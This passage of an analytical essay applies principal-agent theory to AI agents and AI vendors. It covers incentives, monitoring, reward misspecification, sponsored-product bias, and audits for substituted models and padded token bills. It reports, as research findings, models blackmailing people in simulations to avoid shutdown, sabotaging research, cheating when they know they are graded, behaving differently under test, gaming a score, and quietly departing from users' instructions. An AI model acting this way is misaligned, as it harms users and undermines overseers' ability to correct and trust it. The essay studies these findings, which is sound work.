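- The specification gap arises because nobody can write down an objective completely. An AI agent with orders to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without resolving them.
- The information gap arises because the AI agent acts on sources the principal never sees and might have rejected, such as the catalogue page.
- Hidden action, in their usage, means that the principal sees the forty orders but not the steps that led to them.

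The specification gap resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, in which a worker neglects an unmeasured task because he isn't paid for it, except that the AI agent neglects the task because nobody mentioned it.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, would still count this as an agency problem. LaCroix argues that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem between people. A principal with full information can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent behave, so conflict alone is not sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because an agent that wants exactly what the principal wants can still do the wrong thing if it lacks information. LaCroix adds that with AI a badly specified objective can cause the problem by itself.

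Rauba and colleagues disagree on the second point. They hold that unequal information does no harm when incentives are fully aligned and reports are truthful, which is also the more common view in economics. The dispute is partly about definitions. A loyal clerk who pays the wrong supplier by mistake costs the client as much as a dishonest one, and Jensen and Meckling's residual loss could cover both. But the remedies differ, because the loyal clerk needs better instructions and a bonus would be wasted. An agency problem without conflicting interests is therefore still a real problem of delegation, but much of the theory's advice about pay does not apply to it.

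When work is outsourced, the interests that an AI agent lacks usually belong to a person or company nearby in the transaction. The manufacturer's AI agent gained nothing from the forty orders, but the catalogue's owner did. So did the seller of the manufacturer's software, which saved the cost of making the software safer and left it able to obey instructions in a catalogue. In the vendor arrangement, the vendor can exploit the hidden action whether or not the software has goals. It therefore makes sense to treat the vendor as the economic agent and the AI agent as its tool, though some models may come to pursue goals of their own.

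### A person who consents

Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of American common law, an agency relationship arises only when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Kolt explains that a "person" is an individual, an organisation, a government or any other entity that can legally hold rights and owe obligations. Software cannot, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense, however many decisions it makes.

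The economic definition of an agent covers more relationships than the legal one, so even a firm can be an agent in economics but not in law. A vendor that sells invoice software is an economic agent if the client relies on the vendor's effort without being able to observe it, but the law may treat the vendor only as a service provider. The vendor may then owe the client only what their contract says, without the loyalty that a legal agent owes a principal.

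Some scholars apply the legal structure of agency to AI systems anyway. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews this work, including Anat Lior's argument that an AI system can have several principals at once, among them its developer and the company that deploys it, who may share liability. A client that deploys a vendor's invoice software might therefore be liable for the software's errors alongside the developer. Lior rejects making the AI itself a legal person.

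### Kolt's diagnosis

Kolt uses the economic and legal traditions to identify four problems. The running example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment.

The user and the AI system have unequal information both before and after the work. The user may not know beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it ran the shop honestly. The law requires human agents to disclose material facts that they know or should know, but what an AI model "knows" is an open scientific question.

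Authority is unclear because the instruction leaves out nearly every detail, including which products to sell and how to market them. Human agents must interpret such orders reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers might train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

An AI agent's loyalty is in doubt even if it has no self-interest. For-profit companies build the most advanced systems, and an agent could, for instance, use a customer's confidential data to train new models. Delegation to subagents is also a problem, because they may collude or fail without the user finding out.

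Kolt then argues that the three usual remedies run into limits:

- Incentive design aims at motivation, and it isn't clear that pay motivates software. The trouble with AI agents is also often competence. A customer-service system that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case has no motive to correct.
- Monitoring is costly when AI agents work faster than people and take steps that people would not expect. Using people to check systems designed to outperform people is partly self-defeating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways.
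- Enforcement relies on dismissal, penalties and disgrace. Shutting down an AI agent in the middle of important work may be expensive, and fines or a bad reputation don't deter something that values neither money nor esteem.

Kolt concludes from this that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure. The diagnosis is persuasive about the software but less complete about the companies around it. A vendor wants revenue and can pay damages, and Kolt cites an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations. Two of the three limits, on incentives and enforcement, therefore weaken when a solvent vendor is responsible for the work. They are most severe for a client that built its own AI agent and has no vendor to penalize. The limit on monitoring remains in every arrangement, because a vendor has to monitor the same fast software.

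### Shadow principals

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, consider AI agents that serve others besides the user. They use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that quietly influence an AI agent. The user takes no precautions because they believe the agent serves only them. Search engines raised similar worries, but an AI agent can act on a biased answer as well as display it. Stocker and Lehr expect the pressure to grow because advertisers may move their budgets from websites to the AI if AI agents visit websites in place of people.

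A vendor that processes a client's invoices could easily also earn a fee from suppliers who want their money early. If its AI agent pays those suppliers after five days and the others after thirty, the client loses the use of its cash. Agency theory can readily explain this case. The vendor is an agent with a second paymaster, and the more faithfully the software follows the vendor's instructions, the worse the client does. Even *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which regards the AI agent as the user's tool, counts it as wrongdoing if the agent goes beyond its mandate in order to collect training data for its model's provider.

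Stocker and Lehr offer an argument, not measurements, but some evidence suggests that the influence can work. In the first of two studies in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book using an ordinary search page, a chatbot that placed sponsored books first, or a chatbot that actively promoted them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises the two studies, which had 2,012 participants. Active persuasion substantially raised the share who chose a sponsored book compared with search. The share who preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar did not fall significantly, so the study did not show that people valued their books less.

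Users may also have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. This remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products, and it only helps users who suspect that they need it.

### Recommendations that vary with wealth

An AI agent can also act against its user when nobody has paid to influence it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal shopping assistants in about 325,000 trials. They invented 32 users, one for each combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. All the users had the same name, and the wording of their requests gave no hint of their income. A typical request mentioned a meeting in Chicago.

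For each request, the model recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The lists covered flights from $91 to $883, health insurance from $85 to $1,350 a month, and doctoral programmes in computer science. Depending on the trial, the model could look up the user's profile, read the user's emails, or see no personal information. Because prices were fixed, the model could affect what a user paid only by recommending different options.

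Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. The table shows the average difference between rich and poor users for some of these models when they could look up the user's full profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid trials |
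| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

The small gaps have different explanations. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano found the information but made little use of it, which suggests that access to personal data does not inevitably lead to steering by wealth.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users does not necessarily serve them badly. They may like business class, and Priyanshu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the more expensive options made anyone worse off. The evidence is clearer for users who asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy users and $128 to the poor ones, while the difference was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides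 price. They did depart from a plain instruction, but how far varied greatly between models. The users were invented, each conversation had a single turn, and wealth came in only two levels, which may have made wealth easier to detect than it is in real life.

Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", though their design contains no adversary. No airline paid a commission, and they do not assume that the AI has intentions or even preferences. They suggest that a model which has formed a picture of the user may read "cheapest" as "cheapest for someone like this". If so, this is an example of the specification gap that Darapaneni and colleagues describe. Giving the model a maximum price in dollars, which leaves less to interpret, brought the difference close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

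The experiments also reverse the usual information problem. The client in the invoice contract suffers because it knows too little about the contractor, whereas these users did worse because the AI agent knew so much about them. Hiding their financial details removed most of the gap, but hiding other details did not, and sometimes widened it. Without employment data, for example, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. A traveller can perhaps keep bank statements from a booking assistant, but a company will find it harder to hide its bank balance from an AI agent that pays its bills.

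## Whether rewards and penalties work on an AI system

An incentive is a gain or loss that depends on what a party does, that the party can foresee, and that matters to it enough to affect its choice. A bonus for each correct batch of invoices is an incentive for a human contractor. People who talk about giving an AI system incentives may mean something else, because they use the word for all of the following:

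- A payment transfers money, or something else of value, to a party that can keep or use it. The client's fee to the vendor is a payment.
- A reward signal is a number that a training program calculates from a model's output. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This works whether or not the model foresees the score or wants it.
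- An instruction or threat in a prompt is text. The sentence "you will lose your bonus if you pay a forged invoice" may change what a model does even though no bonus exists.

A reward signal affects a model during training. Once the model is at work, its parameters usually stay fixed, so making a wrong payment on Monday doesn't make it more careful on Tuesday unless someone retrains it, changes its instructions or leaves a note that it will read.

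### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters a human contractor who cares about average profit if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose the invoice contractor earns a flat fee and saves 6 a batch by working carelessly. If the client audits 40% of batches and an audit always exposes careless work, the penalty must exceed 15 to deter carelessness. The penalty could be a fine, a forfeited deposit or the loss of future business. The rule for invented hours in Huang and colleagues' model is a version of this condition.

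When an AI agent does the work, the party that acts no longer receives the gain or bears the penalty. The vendor keeps the 6, and the software has no money or income to lose. The probability of detection still matters, because an audit can find a bad payment whoever made it. The audit helps correct the software's mistakes, but the threat of it deters only the vendor.

Some AI models have blackmailed people in simulations to avoid a shutdown, which may suggest that they fear dismissal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offer another explanation for those models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think that gaps in safety training left the model treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI character in fiction would. In a test involving sabotaged research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in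 the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, a threat of dismissal could lead the model to act out a dramatic story instead of doing better work.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss making AI systems legal persons with assets that a court could seize. This would help to compensate victims, but it would deter the software only if the prospect of a loss changed its behaviour. They also raise the possibility that designers could build AI systems with no temptation to shirk, unlike most people, who dislike work. This would remove one reason for monitoring, but others would remain, because the systems are opaque and may pursue goals their designers did not intend.

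### Rewards described in a prompt

Language models can respond very precisely to purely nominal rewards. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had them play a two-player game in which helping a partner means giving up some reward. Each player has a case with several options, one of which is dangerous. Only the partner can find out which one, by giving up reward to make a query, and can then post a warning. A player that doesn't query can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35.

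One version of the game isolates the player's own incentive. The partner follows a script, so a query always leads to team success and the easy question always leads to failure. Success is worth 1 in total, and the player receives a share α of it. If a query costs *k*, the player earns α − *k* by querying and 0.35 by asking the easy question, apart from a sum the player gets either way. A selfish player should query only if α is more than 0.35 + *k*. If *k* is 0.10, for example, α must be more than 0.45.

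Malenfant varied the share and used nine query costs, with 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched almost exactly where the theory predicts. The table shows how often they queried when querying would lose them 0.05, make no difference, or gain them 0.05.

| Model | Loss of 0.05 | No difference | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
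| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own reward, although it always correctly identified which choice gave the higher reward. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized protecting the partner. Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of such cases, but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was smallest. It must therefore have given up reward more often when the loss was larger, whereas a larger loss would normally discourage querying.

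The effect of query costs also depended heavily on the set-up. In the full game, without the scripted partner, Fable 5 queried in 55.6% of cases when queries were free, 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and none when they cost 0.40. A client who had seen only one version would have badly misjudged the model's behaviour in the other.

None of the models could keep or spend what they earned. A model that maximizes a score because the prompt describes one may just be following an instruction. The experiment shows that some models can act like the selfish agent in textbooks when a text describes the payoffs, but it is little evidence of whether they would want a bonus. Evidence on whether models have stable preferences is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which language models chose as if they had consistent preferences, and another that disputes whether those preferences are stable.

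The effects of threatening inspection are no more predictable. A human contractor who knows about audits works more carefully, but a similar notice had the opposite effect on a model described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but otherwise behaved normally, refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that a request would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. A client that told such a model that every invoice would be graded might get worse work.

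That model was designed to be an extreme case. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly the habit of working out what an evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A client that tests whether a warning works may therefore be misled, in this case into thinking the warning is less effective than it is.

### Ray's model of AI teams

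Some economic theory assumes that AI agents respond to pay. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) models a principal who employs *n* identical AI agents and can measure only their total output, with some error. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the measured total. Effort *e* costs an agent ½*ce*², so it raises its effort until the pay from one more unit, *b*, equals the cost of that unit, *ce*, which gives *e* = *b*/*c*.

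Ray also assumes that AI agents dislike risk and that larger teams are harder to measure. For a team of a given size, the best share is

*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcσ*²*G*(*n*)),

where *q* is the price of a unit of output, *r* is the aversion to risk, *σ*² is the basic noise in the measurement, and *G*(*n*) is how that noise grows with the team. More noise calls for a smaller share, as in the older theory. But the principal can also change the size of the team, and Ray shows that this reduces the need to change the share. If *G* is a power of *n*, such as *n*², it removes the need completely.

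For example, suppose *G*(*n*) = *n*² and *rcσ*² = 0.01. The best team has ten members, each with a share of *q*/2. If *σ*² then quadruples, a principal who keeps all ten has to cut each share to *q*/5. A principal who can reduce the team to five does better and can leave each share at *q*/2. Ray concludes that designers should vary the size of AI teams, not their rewards.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about pay is doubtful for the software that companies now buy. Ray has in mind something closer to a program that learns from rewards than to a language model alone, and the assumption is reasonable for such programs while they are still in training. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Haupt and colleagues in which programs of this kind cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. But a finished model that processes invoices doesn't choose its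 effort by comparing *b* with *ce*, so raising *b* would only make the work more expensive.

The assumption that AI agents are averse to risk matters even more, because without it (*r* = 0) the best team in the model becomes infinitely large. Ray also adds a supervising AI agent, which monitors the others only to make its own pay less variable, so it would stop monitoring if it had no aversion to risk. Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike variable pay because a run of low payments could exhaust its budget and force it to power down. This is possible, but few AI agents pay for their own electricity. Ray leaves tests of the theory to future research, and until it is tested, its advice on team size is best treated as a hypothesis about software that learns from rewards.

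### A training reward as an incomplete contract

Reward signals change what models do, but choosing what to reward is difficult. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation that may arise, and practically all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield and Koh, drawing on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, see a close analogy with training rewards. The designer can't list every case either, so nobody can be sure what training optimizes the system for.

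In a small example from Malenfant's game, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The score was meant to encourage players to look for danger. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but players nearly stopped looking, with queries falling from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant placed the danger elsewhere, success fell to 12.5% in one arrangement and to zero in another.

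The analogy fails where a person would notice a gap in the contract. A clerk whose contract says to pay invoices within five days will not knowingly pay a forged one, because everyone in the trade knows what the client would want. Hadfield and Koh point out that much human cooperation relies on relational contracts, informal understandings that last because both sides value future dealings. Shared norms fill in what the parties left out, and a court can settle any remaining dispute over what the written terms required.

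A training program applies its scoring rule as written, even when the result is absurd. Unlike a badly written contract, which leaves a clerk's scruples intact, a badly chosen reward can change the model that the client later puts to work. Models learn many human norms from their training text, and these norms partly fill the gaps in the scoring rule. But a designer can't assume that a model will apply the right norm in a new case, and Hadfield and Koh treat building systems that can do so as an open problem.

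Developers could use another AI model like a court, to judge whether an answer follows the rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that the verdict can change when the judge sees a rule as part of a longer document. In one example, an AI told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule within OpenAI's much longer Model Spec.

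All the models that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the shift was almost always toward leniency. Clearer rules and further training of the judging model helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A real court may also read a clause more narrowly in light of the rest of the contract, but it should not become more lenient just because the contract is long.

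### How far alignment training carries over

No reward can cover every case, so much depends on how a model behaves in situations its training left out. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, carries over to such situations. They used scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior, such as committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

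Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of this kind, about 85 million tokens of text.

A much smaller set of only 3 million tokens did just as well, though it looked quite different. In these conversations a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had nothing to resist. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, so it is less likely to have merely learned to pass the tests. In separate experiments, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved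 AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for the methods that generalized best and also found some that generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

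Training sometimes changes behavior it was not meant to affect. Astral Codex Ten recounts an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure computer code also recommended theft and violence to people who wanted money. So when a developer corrects one fault, the rest of the model's behavior may change very little or a great deal.

Even the good results are only partly reassuring for a client with invoices to process. They concern serious wrongdoing, and a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still approve a change of bank details without checking it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

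### How far pressure on the vendor reaches

The deterrence condition still applies to the vendor, but the vendor has to respond to a penalty by improving the software or the checks on it. How much it will spend depends on how well the available remedies work.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second check costs the vendor 2 a batch and reduces failures from 10% to 5%. The vendor gains by adding it if the penalty for each failure is more than 40. If the check reduces failures only to 9%, the penalty has to be more than 200. If nothing the vendor can do reduces failures, no penalty will improve the work. The penalty then acts as insurance for the client, and the vendor will charge for it.

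The response to rewards can also come in jumps. In Sreenivas and Larson's *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the paid party secretly chooses which model to use and how much computing to use, and it switches models once its share of the reward crosses a threshold. A slightly larger share may therefore lead to only a little more computing, or to a different model.

The experiments on alignment training suggest that pressure on a vendor will often do little to change how a model behaves. Anthropic was able to retrain its own model on thousands of good examples, but the first attempt removed only about a third of the misconduct. A vendor that rents a model from a developer may not be able to retrain it. The law also limits penalties. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold anyone liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. Penalties should therefore do the most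 good where the vendor can limit harm regardless of how the model tends to behave, such as by capping payments or calling the supplier before changing any bank details.

### Whether agency rents measure AI risk

In the original invoice calculation, the human contractor kept a surplus of 8 a batch, which economists call an agency rent, because the client could not see the contractor's work. The economist Robin Hanson used agency rents to criticize a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that AI systems will pursue goals that only resemble people's own and gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson took this to mean that agency rents would become so large that people ended up worse off. He found nothing in the large literature on agency to suggest this, and he put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

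Christiano replied that the forecast requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use to gain power. The main harm would come when they did so. This is a good reply, because a rent measures what an agent gains from a job, not what it does with the gains. Models of agency also usually assume that courts can enforce contracts, but courts might not be able to enforce them against very powerful AI systems.

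Another fear is that an AI system will do something disastrous that its owner never imagined. Most models of agency cannot be used to estimate how likely this is, because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Hanson answered that ordinary agency relationships are full of surprises too, and that economists would have added them to their models if leaving them out had done much harm. A few economists have modelled principals who overlook some of the agent's options. Critics find these models uninformative because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand. Simple models can be useful, but these have to assume an answer to the disputed question of whether people will overlook a catastrophic action.

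Some participants also asked why competition would not eliminate the rents, especially as AI systems are easy to copy. Competition may well reduce them but might not remove them. If a rival with the same costs offers to process the invoices for 15 per correct batch instead of 20, the client should expect careless work, as in the original calculation, and so has reason to refuse.

Even where rents exist, they are a poor measure of what a client could lose. If an AI agent pays a forged invoice for 100,000, neither the software nor its vendor keeps any of the money, so the agency rent is zero. The residual loss, in Jensen and Meckling's sense, is the full 100,000 minus anything the client recovers.

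## Paying a vendor whose choice of model is hidden

A client that outsources invoice processing to a vendor's AI agent may be paying for a particular model, or at least for the quality of work that model would produce. The vendor chooses which model processes each invoice, and the client sees only the result, so the choice is a hidden action. Researchers have studied controlling it by checking which model the vendor uses and by making the vendor's pay depend on the results.

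### Cheaper models and padded bills

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as a vendor secretly using a different model from the one it advertised and billed for. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, or a compressed copy of the advertised model, with its internal numbers stored less precisely to save memory and computing. Some vendors may only want to move requests away from an overloaded machine, but the client still doesn't get what it paid for.

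Vendors usually charge by the token, and they can save a lot by secretly using a cheaper model than the one they bill for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) lists September 2026 prices of $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 50 cents for its GPT-6 Luna. At those prices, a vendor that bills for Sol and uses Luna keeps $9.50 of every $10 it charges for output.

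A vendor can also overstate the number of tokens it used. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and vendors often charge for this text without showing it. They have legitimate reasons to hide it, since it is messy and rivals could copy its methods. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* and found 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible one. The client therefore never saw well over 90% of the tokens on the bill.

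Sun and colleagues give a formula for what a dishonest vendor gains. Leaving out ordinary profit and charges for tools, it comes to

gain = reported tokens × rate for the promised model − actual tokens × rate for the model used.

Suppose a job takes a million tokens, but the vendor reports 1.2 million and bills for Sol while using Luna. It gains 1.2 × $10 − 1 × $0.50 = $11.50 on a job whose fair charge was $10. The vendor can also inflate the count without lying about it, by adding an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can" that makes the model produce real but useless tokens. A complete record of the reasoning would then match the token count on the bill.

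Vendors also have some room to overbill for visible text, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), a model produces the answer "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The vendor could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge double for the same answer. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest vendor can advertise a lower price per token, pad the count until it earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and take the rival's customers.

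A client could ask to see the probability of each token, since odd splits are usually improbable. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is then NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. But the vendor can overcharge without finding the longest one. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens and checks whether the result is plausible. For one small Llama model, it raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the vendor let the model use improbable tokens, and by 0.28% when the vendor excluded more of them. The extra revenue could easily exceed the cost of checking.

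Their remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that when a bill is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, the vendor has no incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens only if each token's price depends solely on its characters. To keep its average profit margin, a vendor can set the price per character to its old price per token multiplied by its average number of tokens per character. But a client can count only the characters it sees, so this remedy doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

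*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a test run of OpenAI's o3 model that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden tokens. Overstating those tokens by 30% could cost the client over $12,000. The paper proposes estimating the hidden count from the question and the answer. This is difficult because the same question can lead to reasoning of very different lengths. When Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length, fewer than half of the predictions were accurate on any of four sets of tasks, even in a version of the test that counted anything within 25% as accurate. *Token Inflation* (2026) adds that a dishonest vendor can evade the existing audits of token counts.

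### What an audit can detect

Cai and colleagues examined the main ways to detect a substituted model from outside.

| Method | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on the style of each model's answers | A model from another family, and often a smaller one from the same family | On compressed copies it does no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | The model's family | The vendor can instruct the model to give another name |
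| A statistical comparison of many answers | Compression of some large models | It finds nothing if the vendor substitutes only 20% of the time |
| Scores on standard tests | A much weaker model | The vendor can recognise the test questions and use the right model for them |
| The probabilities the model assigns to tokens | Even compression or a small change of version | The vendor may not supply them, and the client needs its own copy of the model |
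| Secure hardware that certifies which model is running | Any change of model | The vendor has to install it |

Compression is the hardest change to detect from answers alone. On a broad test of knowledge, for example, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a compressed copy 77.8%. The client may not lose much when the scores are that close, but the difference on its own work can be larger than the average.

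Secure hardware gives the best guarantee that a vendor is running the model it promised, and the loss of speed is fairly small. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, it slowed a server's text output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once, and by about 15% when only one ran. The client then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the vendor. But a vendor that profits from swapping models has no reason to install secure hardware unless clients insist.

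More recent work has made the outside checks much better. Models asked to pick something at random have persistent favourites, and Miao and colleagues use these to audit vendors. The auditor makes five simple requests to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each request is repeated 50 times, and the answers are compared with 1,000 answers to the same request from a source known to use the right model. A chi-squared test then gives a p-value for each request, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two sources used the same model in the same way.

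The audit combines the five p-values by averaging tan[π(½ − *p*)], which is zero when *p* is 0.5 and about 318 when *p* is 0.001, and then converts the result back to a p-value. A plain average of the p-values would hide a strong result from one request if the other four were uninformative. With this method, if one request gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference.

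Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, with each posing as each of the others. For the four promised models they examined most closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so a client could afford to check its vendor every day.

The audit can raise the same alarm for a change in the vendor's settings or hidden instructions as for a change of model. The vendor may also recognise the audit's odd requests and send only those to the promised model. The experiment used 16 distinct models, so it doesn't show whether the audit would detect a compressed copy. The audit also needs a source the client trusts for comparison. A client can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, but the audit doesn't work against a developer that quietly changes the model it sells directly.

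### How often vendors substitute

The clearest evidence on how often vendors substitute a different model comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers and audited 24 offerings from three of them. In 11 of the 24 (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the answers matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

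Errors in the method cannot explain most of these failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. Two services sold something that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, as GPT-5.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A vendor trying to save money would be unlikely to do this on purpose, so careless routing or a mistaken match seems more likely.

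Passing the check didn't guarantee quality either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cause can't be determined from the gap alone. It hardly matters to clients whether the vendor changed the model or ran the right one badly, so they have reason to test the work as well as the model's identity.

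These figures are not a reliable estimate for vendors that sign contracts with companies. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper appeared. Such sellers have almost nothing to lose. An established vendor with assets and long-term clients has more to lose and probably substitutes models less often, but the study gives no way to tell how much less often.

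### A contract with selective inspection

A client can also pay for good results and let the vendor choose the model. This requires measuring the results, and good measurements cost money. Dye's *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (1986) analysed when a principal should pay for a closer look at an agent's work. According to Saig and colleagues, Dye found that a very simple inspection policy is best under several assumptions, including that the agent dislikes risk. They consider this assumption less suitable for AI vendors.

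Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, build a model for this newer case:

- The client commits to a contract, which states when it will inspect and what it will pay in each case.
- The vendor secretly chooses one of several models. Using model *i* costs it *c*ᵢ.
- The client receives a free but unreliable signal *k*, such as the length of the answer.
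- If the contract calls for an inspection after that signal, the client spends *d*ₖ and learns a more accurate outcome *j*, such as a human reviewer's verdict.
- The client pays *s*ₖ if it did not inspect, or *t*ₖⱼ if it did. No payment can be negative.

The contract is "adaptive" because the decision to inspect depends on the signal. If the vendor uses model *i*, it can expect to receive

*T*ᵢ = Σₖ *q*ᵢ(*k*) × [(1 − *p*ₖ)*s*ₖ + *p*ₖ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ(*j*|*k*)*t*ₖⱼ].

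Here *q*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability that model *i* produces signal *k*, and *q*ᵢ(*j*|*k*) is the probability that an inspection then finds outcome *j*. For now *p*ₖ is 1 if the client inspects after signal *k* and 0 if it doesn't. The vendor picks the model with the largest *T*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ. The client wants the contract that leaves it the most after paying for the work and the inspections.

Finding this contract is easy when the vendor has only a few models to choose from. Finding the best contract for getting the vendor to use the most expensive model is also easy if the signal and the inspection are independent, for example when the client tests two separate random samples of the work. The client then needs to pay for only one combination of signal and outcome. Without conditions like these, no known fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best result.

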